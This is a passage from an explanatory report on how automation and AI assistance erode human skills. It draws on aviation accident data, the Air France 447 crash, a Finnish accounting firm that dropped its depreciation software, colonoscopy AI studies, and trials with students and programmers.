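They listed poor training, excessive workload and similar problems of people and organizations separately.

Endsley agreed that the field needed a better definition. She largely shared four of the objections raised by Wickens and colleagues but disagreed with their main one, because she accepted that the stuck valve was representative of many real automation failures. She objected, however, that the classification mixes causes with effects. An operator may misunderstand the software because of bad training or because the software is too complicated, and the classification puts those two causes in different places. She also saw no evidence that people respond differently to the different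 classes. Skraaning and Jamieson conceded that they did not have this evidence yet and said they were running experiments to get it. In those experiments, single operators run a simulated small reactor in which, for example, the automation hides a fault or two automatic systems work against each other.

Endsley argued that the lumberjack effect is a matter of probability. More automation makes people more likely to lose awareness and recover badly, so a few studies that don't find the effect do not refute it. She also cited another researcher's list of 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation, and classed 58 percent as cases in which pilots were out of the loop or lost awareness. These cases show that the problem occurs among professionals outside the laboratory, but not that it gets worse with more automation, because a list of accidents leaves out the flights on which pilots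 recovered and comparable flights with less automation.

Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the model makes universal predictions, so its supporters should either demonstrate them in lifelike settings or modify the model. Endsley is right that a claim about probability can hold despite some null results. But the claim is testable only if it includes a rough estimate of the effect's size and the conditions under which it appears. Otherwise its supporters can dismiss every null result as an exception.

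The definition of failure determines which experiments count as tests of the lumberjack effect. Under the narrow definition, the Halden experiment does not test the effect, and the 737 Max crashes are not evidence for it. Under the broadest definition, which Wickens leaned toward in his NASA talk, any behavior that surprises the operator is a failure, so a procedure system that unexpectedly halts over a stuck valve would seem to count. But operators who understand what is happening are not surprised, so this definition tends to exclude the events they handle well, and the remaining events show poor recovery almost by definition. Researchers can avoid this problem by specifying which event counts as a failure before the experiment starts and using the same event at every degree of automation.

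Several of the 15 commentaries on the classification widened the definition of automation failure further. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, placed failures within whole systems of people and machines. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discussed the concept's limits as the system's boundaries expand. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) shifted the emphasis from the failure to the display, which should show the crew what the automation is doing whether it fails or performs as designed. This is sensible design advice, but it doesn't specify which failures to stage in an experiment.

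This narrow focus has left a gap in the evidence. Kanaan and Donmez used the classification to sort 93 failure events from research on automated driving, and found only two studies that had staged a systemic failure. The lumberjack effect may hold for such failures, or be stronger for them because nothing visibly breaks, but few studies have tested this.

### The same tool in different failures

In an office, the same program can help with one failure and cause another. If the warehouse scanners stop working and no delivery notes arrive, the invoice software can still list the open orders and show the clerks which suppliers to call. More automation may well strengthen recovery in such a case, as Wickens and colleagues suggested. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found something similar in a complex control environment. People reported less workload at higher levels of automation in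 both normal and disrupted periods, and performance varied least between people at the highest level. The Halden crews, however, did not handle the stuck valve any better with more automation, so a firm should not assume that it will help.

If the invoice software applies a wrong rule, the clerks lose the tool they would normally use to fix the errors. The laboratory findings on recovery, and the doubts about them, then apply more directly. Retraining the clerks to use the software better would help little, because they need to be able to approve invoices without it.

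The scanners might also keep running but send last month's deliveries. The software would match invoices against the wrong records and pay for chairs that never came, while the clerk's screen looked normal. She could find the error only through a source outside the software, such as a phone call to the warehouse. A manager planning for disruptions should therefore ask, for each one, whether the software would still be running and whether its data would still be right. Relying on the invoice software during a scanner outage is reasonable, but that plan will fail if the scanners are sending wrong data and nobody calls the warehouse.

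## Airline pilots: safer flying overall and weaker skills when automation stops

Aviation records are a better guide than laboratory experiments to how often real automation fails and how much harm the failures do, because investigators examine nearly every airliner crash and the industry counts nearly every flight. In these records, more automated airliners are far safer. The evidence on how well pilots manage without the automation is less reassuring.

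### Fewer crashes with each generation

In *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), Airbus sorts large passenger and cargo jets into four generations by technology. The table gives its ten-year average accident rates for the three most recent generations.

| Generation | In service from | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights | Aircraft lost per million flights |
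|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilot and automatic throttle | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, computer navigation, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1988 | Flight control computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The figures for generations 3 and 4 cover the ten years to 2025. The figures for generation 2 aircraft are older because few of them still fly.

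Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its aircraft made 79 percent of the generation 4 flights in 2025. It left out the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet settled the cause. Adding it would raise the generation 4 rate by about 0.01 at most. Airbus also places the Boeing 737 Max in generation 3, although an automatic system pushed the nose down in both of its crashes. Moving those two crashes to generation 4 would narrow the gap but not close it. A more serious problem is that training, regulation and safety culture improved over the same decades. Airbus credits them too, and the rates combine their effects with those of the technology.

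Some of the safety gain also came from automation that takes little work away from the pilot. Fatal collisions with terrain by aircraft under control fell by 87 percent from generation 2 to generation 3, which Airbus attributes to better navigation displays and terrain warnings. These inform the crew, and the protections in generation 4 act only when the aircraft nears a limit. Pilots lose far less practice to such aids and protections than to an autopilot that flies for eight hours.

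A single year is a poor guide to such rare events. The airlines' trade association IATA counted 1.32 accidents of all kinds per million flights in 2025, down from 1.42 the year before, but deaths rose from 244 to 394, mainly because of two crashes (newmobility.news, *IATA Safety Report 2025*, 2026). There were no accidents from loss of control in flight that year, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

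Accident rates may have fallen over the long term because failures became rarer, so the decline does not show that pilots recover from failures as well as they used to.

### Four minutes on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams found the wreck almost two years later at a depth of 3,900 metres. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation authority, the BEA, uses the flight recorders to reconstruct the last minutes of the flight.

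The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot when the captain left for a rest break at about 2:02. Two copilots stayed in the cockpit. The one flying had 2,936 hours of flight experience, and the other had 6,547.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot switched off, followed by the automatic thrust. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the measured speeds no longer agreed. The flight controls also changed to a reserve mode without the usual stall protection. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

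The pilot flying took the controls and pulled the nose up. A stall warning sounded twice, briefly. Eleven seconds after the autopilot switched off, his colleague said they had lost the speeds. The pilot flying moved the stick almost from stop to stop to control the roll, and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. His colleague read out the warning messages in a disorganized way, then saw that the aircraft was climbing and asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

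The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. About 45 seconds into the emergency, the roll was under control and the wings met the air at an angle of less than five degrees. Then the stall warning started sounding continuously. The pilot flying set the engines to maximum thrust and pulled the nose up again. He kept pulling up after all three speed displays agreed, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet before it began to fall. His colleague took over the controls, but the pilot flying took them back almost at once without announcing it.

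The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot had switched off. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, and its wings met the air at more than 40 degrees. During the next few seconds the speed readings became invalid and the stall warning, which had sounded for 54 seconds, stopped. Later, when the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had switched off.

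### Awareness, complacency or lost skill

The BEA described the accident as a chain of events, most of them failures of understanding. The crew did not connect the lost speeds with the procedure for that fault, did not recognize that the aircraft was approaching a stall, and never diagnosed the stall itself. Loss of situation awareness therefore fits the accident best. It is less clear that the automation caused this loss by leaving the pilots idle. In the minutes before, they had discussed the temperature and the turbulence, warned the cabin crew, adjusted the weather radar and turned 12 degrees, probably to avoid bad weather. They seem to have lost awareness of the situation only after the handover, when they faced false speeds, a string of messages and, later, a stall warning that was misleadingly silent.

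Complacency explains little of what happened in the cockpit, because the pilots noticed the failure at once. The organizations around them had been slower to respond. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, Airbus and Air France already knew the probes had a weakness, and work to replace them began two days before the crash. The European regulator had analysed earlier icing events and decided not to make the replacement mandatory.

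Lost skill may have contributed to the crash. The pilot flying pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and long-haul work had given him little practice at the controls. In the previous six months he had flown 368 hours but made only 18 takeoffs and 16 landings. His training may also have been too thin. Air France's course for the smaller Airbus A320, which he took in 2004, contained no exercise with unreliable airspeed. He did one in a simulator four months before the crash, and the other two pilots had done one in the same training season, yet nobody applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure that night. The records cannot show whether his skill had faded or had never been adequate.

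A single crash also can't show that crews with less automation would have done better. But it illustrates a difficulty that few of the laboratory tasks include. The pilots had to take over an aircraft that was harder to fly than usual, because the fault that switched off the autopilot also removed the stall protection and the speed readings.

### Rusty hands and lost procedures

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked whether airline pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation keep and lose the same skills as pilots who stop flying. They started from a 1971 study in which pilots learned to fly by instruments and then did not fly for four months. These pilots still scanned the instruments and moved the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the steps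 and picturing where the aircraft was.

In a NASA simulator, researchers tested how well sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours, could control the plane by hand. The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and an aborted landing by hand, either with or without a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. They also flew the arrival on autopilot.

The pilots' hand flying was rusty but mostly sound. On the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed 8 percent of the time on autopilot, 23 percent by hand with the flight director and an automatic throttle, and 15 percent by hand with neither. These differences were not statistically significant. In the aborted landing, they missed 38 percent of the assigned speeds with partial help and 6 percent with none.

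The researchers then switched off the flight management computer, which follows the route and shows the aircraft's position on a map, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons. Nearly all could still operate the beacon equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next, which Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work". Four of the 16 did not set the final approach course printed on their chart. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who can't see the runway must give up the landing, and three descended below the permitted height. Only one pilot made no errors of this kind.

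Finally, the researchers turned off the system that announces instrument faults and introduced three faults. The pilots almost always remarked that something was wrong, but many did not find out what. When one altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 followed it more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude, and five never compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit. The last fault was a blocked airspeed system, similar to the one on Air France 447. Fifteen pilots followed the false speed until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, which the Air France pilot had not done, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

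About every two minutes, the pilots also reported what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time on autopilot and 7 percent of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (r = 0.76). Perhaps pilots who stop paying attention to the automation lose the skills it replaces. But the correlations come from only 16 pilots, and some of them may be less attentive in everything they do.

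The experiment has other limits. It had no earlier tests of these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so the researchers inferred the decline from the pilots' strong early training and lack of recent practice. The copilot in the simulator had instructions not to point out problems that a real copilot would mention. The pilots' good hand control may also reflect their generation, since all 16 had trained thoroughly in flying without a flight director. Casner and colleagues warned that the result may not hold for pilots who never reach that level.

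Other studies found more problems with hand control. Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. On average they flew every one below the standard for a US airline licence, although they believed they had kept their skill. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach and concluded that automation erodes fine motor skill. The results may differ partly because Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation. Manual skills do seem to decline, but thinking skills failed more often in the one study that tested both.

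This is bad news for offices, where almost all the skill is mental. A clerk who takes invoicing back when the software fails will still be able to type, but she may no longer know which payments have gone out, which document to trust when two disagree, or what to check next. Approving the software's proposals will not maintain these abilities, just as following the flight director does not teach a pilot where the aircraft is. These studies did not test clerks, though, and office workers usually have more time than pilots to look things up.

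### Advice to fly by hand

Regulators have mostly responded with advice. In *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a safety alert to airlines, the US Federal Aviation Administration reported that flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when workload is low, and noted that extra crew members on long flights may leave some pilots with little practice.

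Four years later, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) listed manoeuvres the agency had added to required training, including recovery from a stall and manual flight without reliable airspeed. It went further than the first alert by advising airlines to encourage pilots to hand-fly whole departures and arrivals when conditions permit, but it advised against fixed quotas of manual hours unless scientific evidence supports them. The alert refers airlines to the study by Casner and colleagues, but it counts hand-flying with the flight director as manual flight. Casner and colleagues thought this probably does too little to keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) later combined manual flying, the use of automated systems and the monitoring of both into one set of recommended practices.

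European regulators are more cautious than the FAA about letting pilots practice manual flying with passengers on board. In its June 2025 revision of the bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practice on commercial flights, and notes that the FAA's guidance allows for extensive manual flying. The bulletin is not binding, and EASA judged that the problem did not justify a mandatory directive. Airline policies in Europe still range from requiring full automation except during takeoff and landing to encouraging pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height.

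There is little evidence on how much pilots practice hand flying. Halldale's trade report *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of some 22 airlines, about 30 percent of which admitted to knowing little about their pilots' manual proficiency. All the European airlines reported practice both in simulators and on ordinary flights, but the training managers and chief pilots who answered were describing their own programmes. Comments in the survey suggest that less experienced pilots hand-fly less than their seniors, though they need the practice most. Massy-Beresford and Broderick's *ICAO Study* reports that a working group of the UN's aviation agency found many pilots too reliant on automation and weak in basic hand flying.

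Pilots lack practice in hand flying partly because airlines record flight data and flag deviations. Survey respondents said pilots leave the autopilot on because they fear being flagged. EASA advises airlines to use the same data to weigh the benefits of hand flying against its drawbacks. If an airline does this without assuring pilots that small deviations during practice won't count against them, pilots may practice less.

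## An accounting firm that replaced its automated software

Airlines train pilots in simulators in case they have to fly without the autopilot. In 2015, a Finnish accounting firm took away software that had done one of its accountants' hardest tasks for years, and it had prepared them much less well to work without it.

Researchers came across the case by accident in November 2016. They were asking the firm's staff how automation had changed accounting work when three experienced accountants said they were struggling with a task the software used to do. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, based on 18 interviews. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller account, based on 25 interviews in total with 16 people. Thirteen worked at the firm,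 two at the software company and one at the national association of accounting firms.

The researchers do not name the firm, which had nearly 1,000 employees and annual revenue of about €130 million. The accountants they studied kept the books of other companies, including energy companies with complex accounts.

### Two sets of figures for one truck

A fixed asset is something a company uses for years, such as a truck or a building. Accountants spread its purchase price over those years, which they call depreciation. In Finland they often have to do this in two ways because the accounting and tax rules differ.

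Suppose a truck costs €100,000 and the company writes off €10,000 a year in its own accounts. The tax rules let it write off 25 percent of the remaining value each year, which is €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second. The difference between the total write-offs is €15,000 after one year and €23,750 after two, and the accountants have to record it every year for every asset. If they don't, the accounts and the tax reports stop agreeing, and the mismatch gets harder to trace as it grows.

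The rules change often, and the official guidance gives little practical help with the forms. Accountants therefore learn the task mostly by doing it.

### From one button back to Excel

In 2008 the firm bought software made for this task. (The researchers at first dated it to 2005, but the later date fits better with when the staff involved joined.) The accountants typed in the price of each asset and a depreciation method. The software then calculated both sets of figures, recorded the gap, and produced a report laid out like the official tax form. It even supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The software company updated it whenever the law changed. It worked by fixed rules and used no machine learning, as Rinta-Kahila (2024) points out in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*

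This was a high degree of automation, and routine performance improved as the lumberjack effect predicts. The frequent errors and unclear items in the firm's reports disappeared. The accountants seldom had to deal with the tax office any more, had time for other work, and liked their jobs better.

In 2015 the firm's top managers decided to move everything onto one central accounting system, which had no functions for fixed assets. They did not realize how much the old software did. As Rinta-Kahila told Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*, they expected that any fixed-asset accountant could manage without it. The accountants asked for certain features in the new system, but they could not ask for functions they didn't know the old software had. One accountant recalled that the planners left out what they called a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that recorded the yearly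 gap.

The accountants went back to working in Excel. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had recorded the gap since the switch, because the software had always done it and the accountants had not known it was part of the work. It is uncertain how long the omission went unnoticed. One accountant remembered noticing after a year, but Rinta-Kahila and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the entries had been missing for two.

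One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. The firm had to hire consultants from the company whose software it had just dropped, and they traced the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports. An accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions. The researchers do not report how many clients were affected or what the repair cost, so it is impossible to weigh the damage against seven years of savings.

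### How the accountants relearned the task

The accountants began with the old client files, which they could still open in an offline copy of the software. They copied its reports into Excel and worked backward to find out how it had reached its figures. They also read the software's manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law.

The firm ran workshops on example cases, sent accountants to courses at the Chamber of Commerce, and made attendance compulsory. The accountants also wrote manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving. The head of the unit also stopped letting team leaders settle every question, so that the whole team would have the knowledge. The firm tried again to automate the more repetitive parts of the work only after these changes.

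The team leader called this period "really excruciating", but it could have been worse. The software company was still in business and willing to help, and the old files were still readable. A firm whose supplier had gone bankrupt would have neither the help nor the readable files. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, uses the case to warn more generally that when an organization removes a system, the skills it displaced do not come back by themselves.

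### One turn of the loop

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a causal loop model, a diagram whose arrows show which things increase or reduce others. They start from a pattern management writers call "shifting the burden". A tired person can sleep more or drink coffee. Coffee works at once, but a person who relies on it has less reason to sleep more, and then needs more coffee. At the firm, the burden was a tedious task, and the accountants could either get good at it or hand it to the software.

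The loop starts when accountants hand a task over. The software gets it right every time, so they become complacent and stop thinking about what it is doing. The firm's software had a help key that explained each step, but the accountants rarely pressed it. Accountants also stop keeping their knowledge up to date, since the software will account for any new tax law. One recalled that her attention often drifted during internal training because the subject seemed to concern the software and not her. Finally, accountants stop checking the results. Those at the firm sent reports to the tax agency without examining them and pasted the software's prepared answers into their replies, although they were legally responsible for both. Once accountants have forgotten part of what they knew and missed what has changed since, doing the task themselves would be harder, which gives them one more reason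 to leave it to the software.

Managers went through a similar loop. The software saved time and the unit's results improved, so they saw no reason to insist that accountants keep up their skills. The firm had appointed one accountant to attend outside training and pass the knowledge on, but it only encouraged the others to take part and never tested them. That accountant disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterward, taking much of the remaining expertise. The researchers expect managers to become less complacent in professions under stronger outside pressure, such as medicine.

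The model explains the direction of the change but gives no speeds or sizes, and the interviews can't show that the loop continued. Reliance may have grown a little every year, as the model implies, or the accountants may have relied on the software completely within months and then lost their skills through disuse. They would have been equally helpless in 2015 either way, but the remedies differ. A manager can step in after a few years if reliance builds up slowly, but the firm needs regular practice from the start if reliance is complete within months.

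### Why nobody noticed

People usually find out that they have lost a skill when they try to use it, and for seven years nobody at the firm had to. Meanwhile, all the usual indicators improved, as the work took less time and the tax office and the auditors had no complaints. They could not tell from a correct report whether the accountant who sent it understood it.

Asking the accountants how good they were would not have helped much either, because people can't report a gap they don't know about. One of them had never done the task by hand before the software arrived, so she had never learned the skill, and working with the software gave her no reason to learn it.

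The loss was partly visible, though. According to the researchers' interview notes, people had raised the possibility of skill erosion, but nobody acted on it. The head of the unit, who knew the task well, once asked an accountant where certain numbers in a tax report came from, and the accountant said they came from the software's report. Any manager who understood the task could have revealed the problem in any year by asking that question.

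### Years instead of minutes

Like volunteers in the laboratory, the accountants did well with a high degree of automation and badly without it. But their managers withdrew software that had never malfunctioned, and the accountants knew in advance. They could also look things up, phone a colleague or think about a problem overnight, so momentary inattention explains little here. The remaining explanation is lost knowledge. The case matters mainly because short experiments provide the least evidence for this mechanism.

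Pilots notice at once when the autopilot switches off. The accountants had more time to react, but they produced wrong balance sheets for months because nothing told them that a step was missing. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* cites related driving research, which found that people take longer to resume control when they feel no time pressure.

The loss was also collective. In most experiments each person works alone, but in a firm one colleague who still knows the job can help the others. That makes a firm safer than a lone operator only while that colleague stays. At this firm the knowledge had moved to the software company, giving it bargaining power over its former customer.

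Lost skill may not explain every error after 2015, since the firm's reports had often contained errors before 2008 too. Bad planning of the switch also contributed. If someone had listed everything the old software did before the firm decided to turn it off, the list would have included the missing step. But only a person who understood the task could have written that list, so the bad planning resulted partly from the lost skill.

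### What one firm can establish

Professionals with long experience relied on software that worked almost flawlessly, and several years later they could not do a task that their profession expects of them. One of them had been at the firm for 15 years and knew the task well before the software came. This is only one case, but it shows that experience does not always protect people from losing a skill.

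The case can't show how often this happens. The researchers learned of it because it had gone wrong, and they note that firms are reluctant to talk about such failures. Only four of the interviewees had lost skills themselves, and they described past years from memory. Nobody tested their skills before, during or after they used the software, as researchers have since begun to do with people who use AI tools. In 2018, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggested a better design that would compare firms that had dropped the software with similar firms that had kept it.

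To find out whether the model made sense elsewhere, the researchers held two group discussions at other accounting companies, in November 2022 and January 2023, with two people at each. They sent the participants a three-page summary, walked them through the diagram, and asked whether it was clear, important and useful. All four considered skill erosion a real problem and said it had already come up among their colleagues. One described pressure to automate as much as possible while the firm's professional credibility was at stake. They also said that relying on software can relieve overall work pressure, a benefit missing from the diagram.

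These discussions suggest that accountants recognize the description, but they do not show that skills had eroded at the other two companies. The researchers also chose the participants partly for their interest in the subject.

### Safeguards

Because skills are hard to measure, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues advise managers to look for warning signs in how people work. Managers can check whether employees know what the software is doing, whether they keep their knowledge current, and whether they examine the results. The researchers also suggest including the upkeep of skills in performance reviews.

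In an interview with Athow (2025), *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating*, two of the researchers suggested that employees could meet regularly to solve unusual cases together, train without the automation, and justify selected results in periodic audits. Firms could also estimate how likely a tool is to suddenly become unavailable, a risk that some financial regulators now require firms to consider. With generative AI, the supplier may replace the underlying model, and instructions that worked for a long time may stop working. The customer can then face a change like the one in 2015 without having chosen it.

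*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) contains similar ideas, including reviews with the AI switched off, drills in which people first do the work by hand, and practice during part of the time saved.

Nobody has tested these measures in a case like this one, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues leave that to future research. But the firm's history gives reason to doubt the milder ones. It already had training sessions and software with built-in explanations, and the accountants ignored both. They relearned the work when they had to do it themselves. A firm could arrange this with little effort by having each accountant calculate one small client's depreciation by hand every year and compare the result with the software's report. At this firm, the exercise would probably have exposed the missing step the first time.

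### Which skills are worth keeping

The researchers accept that some skills are not worth the time it takes to practice them. Drivers of automatic cars lose little by forgetting how to change gears, and maintaining obsolete skills leaves less time to learn useful ones. The firm's accounting manager told the researchers that profit margins in outsourced accounting were thin and that manual work on fixed assets used up almost all of them. He still considered the software highly beneficial. If the firm had kept the software, the loss of skill might never have mattered.

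*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) presents an economic model of AI at work that separates the productivity gain any worker gets from a tool from the gain that grows with the worker's expertise. Where expertise matters, workers who lose skill also benefit less from the tool, so the loss lowers their productivity every day. The accounting software seems to have provided mostly the first kind of gain. Its sales manager said that people could use it with quite limited knowledge of the subject. Losing the skill therefore did the firm almost no harm until the software was gone, and then a great deal at once.

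*When Not to Automate* (2026) proposes scores to help organizations decide which roles to keep in human hands. One score, for the loss of expert knowledge, is 0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality, where codifiability is how fully rules can capture the work. A programmer had already captured nearly all of the fixed-asset task in rules, so the first term, which has the largest weight, would have been close to zero. On this score alone, the task would have looked fairly safe to automate. The firm was weak on a separate resilience score, which takes into account whether people can still do the work by hand.

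Accountants also have a legal reason to keep the skill. They are responsible for the tax reports they file, and serious misconduct can lead to a prison sentence. They can't responsibly sign a report they can't check. The EU's AI Act similarly requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, but Gan and Gan note that it does not specify how those people should stay competent once the AI does the routine work.

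A firm needs enough accountants fluent in each task to keep its clients' books correct while the others relearn it, and one is too few because that person can resign.

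## Doctors, programmers and students after AI help is withdrawn

Unlike the Finnish accounting firm, four endoscopy centres in Poland had records of how well people worked before their software arrived. At the end of 2021 they began using an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the doctors' unassisted examinations from about three months before the system arrived and three months after.

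### Fewer growths found in Poland

After the AI system arrived, it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared only the 1,443 examinations done without AI. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the system arrived, while the doctors were getting used to it. The 19 doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

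The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer. The rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The rate fell at all four centres, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

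But the patients may have changed in other ways. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists for other examinations. The number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. If the people on the waiting lists were healthier, doctors would have found fewer growths without any loss of skill.

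The results on AI days fit this explanation. In the second period, doctors with AI found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, less often than they had without AI a few months earlier. Yet a pooled analysis of 44 randomized trials, cited in Zhou's (2025) review of the Polish study, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, put detection at 44.7 percent with AI and 36.7 percent without. Either the later patients had fewer growths, or the doctors had become worse even with help. Budzyń and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, though their data can't settle the question. They suspect that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it.

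Chance may also have played a part, since the two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest drops. Zhou points out that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, so they couldn't check whether doctors had started to hurry. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination.

Even if the doctors did get worse, skill erosion seems an unlikely reason. Three months is a short time for people with decades of experience, and they still did almost half of their examinations unaided. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less over the image when AI was marking growths. Similarly, the air traffic control volunteers stopped looking closely at aircraft that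 weren't highlighted. The Polish doctors may have kept waiting for the marker out of habit when they worked without AI.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argued that doctors may be shifting their effort from spotting growths to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. They advise hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately and to schedule practice with the AI off. In a reply to this and other letters, three of the researchers behind the Polish study said they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive conclusions.

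### No lasting loss in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) is the closest thing to a replication of the Polish study, which Mori also worked on. The researchers followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was withdrawn. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

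| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was withdrawn, neither group did significantly better or worse than before the AI was introduced, although Pedersen and colleagues had expected the gain to last.

This trial is larger than the Polish study and the researchers planned it in advance, but it doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a drop from 28 percent to roughly 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may have largely ignored it and never come to rely on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and by the last phase they had been in the study for about two years on average, so ordinary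 progress could have hidden some loss.

The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear some time after AI is withdrawn. That would help a hospital that drops the system permanently more than one that has an outage, because doctors would be at their worst in the first days. An average over a hundred examinations per doctor could easily hide a bad first week.

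There is little other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identified only the Polish study as direct evidence on whether doctors keep their skills after using AI. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues. Unaided detection did not decline in that study, but there too the doctors may have improved with time.

### Better practice and worse exams

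Researchers can test learning more cleanly because they can randomly assign who gets AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this kind with nearly 1,000 high school students in mathematics. According to PsyPost, the trial ran in a large Turkish school in autumn 2023 and took four 90-minute sessions. In each session, students first solved practice problems with their notes and textbook, then took an exam without help. During practice, one group also had an ordinary chat window based on GPT-4. Another had a version that gave hints and had instructions to protect learning, written with input from teachers. A third group had no AI.

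Students with the ordinary chat window got practice grades 48 percent higher than the group without AI, but their exam grades were 17 percent lower. With the tutor version, practice grades were 127 percent higher, but exam grades were about the same as without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought both AI groups were doing well. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that the students who used AI were also too optimistic about what they had learned.

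Programmers learning something new lost about as much and gained less. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. All then took a quiz without AI.

The AI users scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.01), or about 15 percent of the available points, although the paper gives 17 percent. The Decoder reports average scores of about 50 percent with AI and 65 percent without, and average times of about 23 and 25 minutes. The time difference could be due to chance, but it slightly understates the help from AI because four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with it finished. In a pilot with 20 people, AI users were clearly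 faster, but much of the other group's trouble was with basic Python. Shen and Tamkin then gave everyone Python hints, and most of the speed advantage disappeared.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need most when they check code written by AI. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves. Shen and Tamkin did this work at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so the result runs against the company's commercial interest.

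They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

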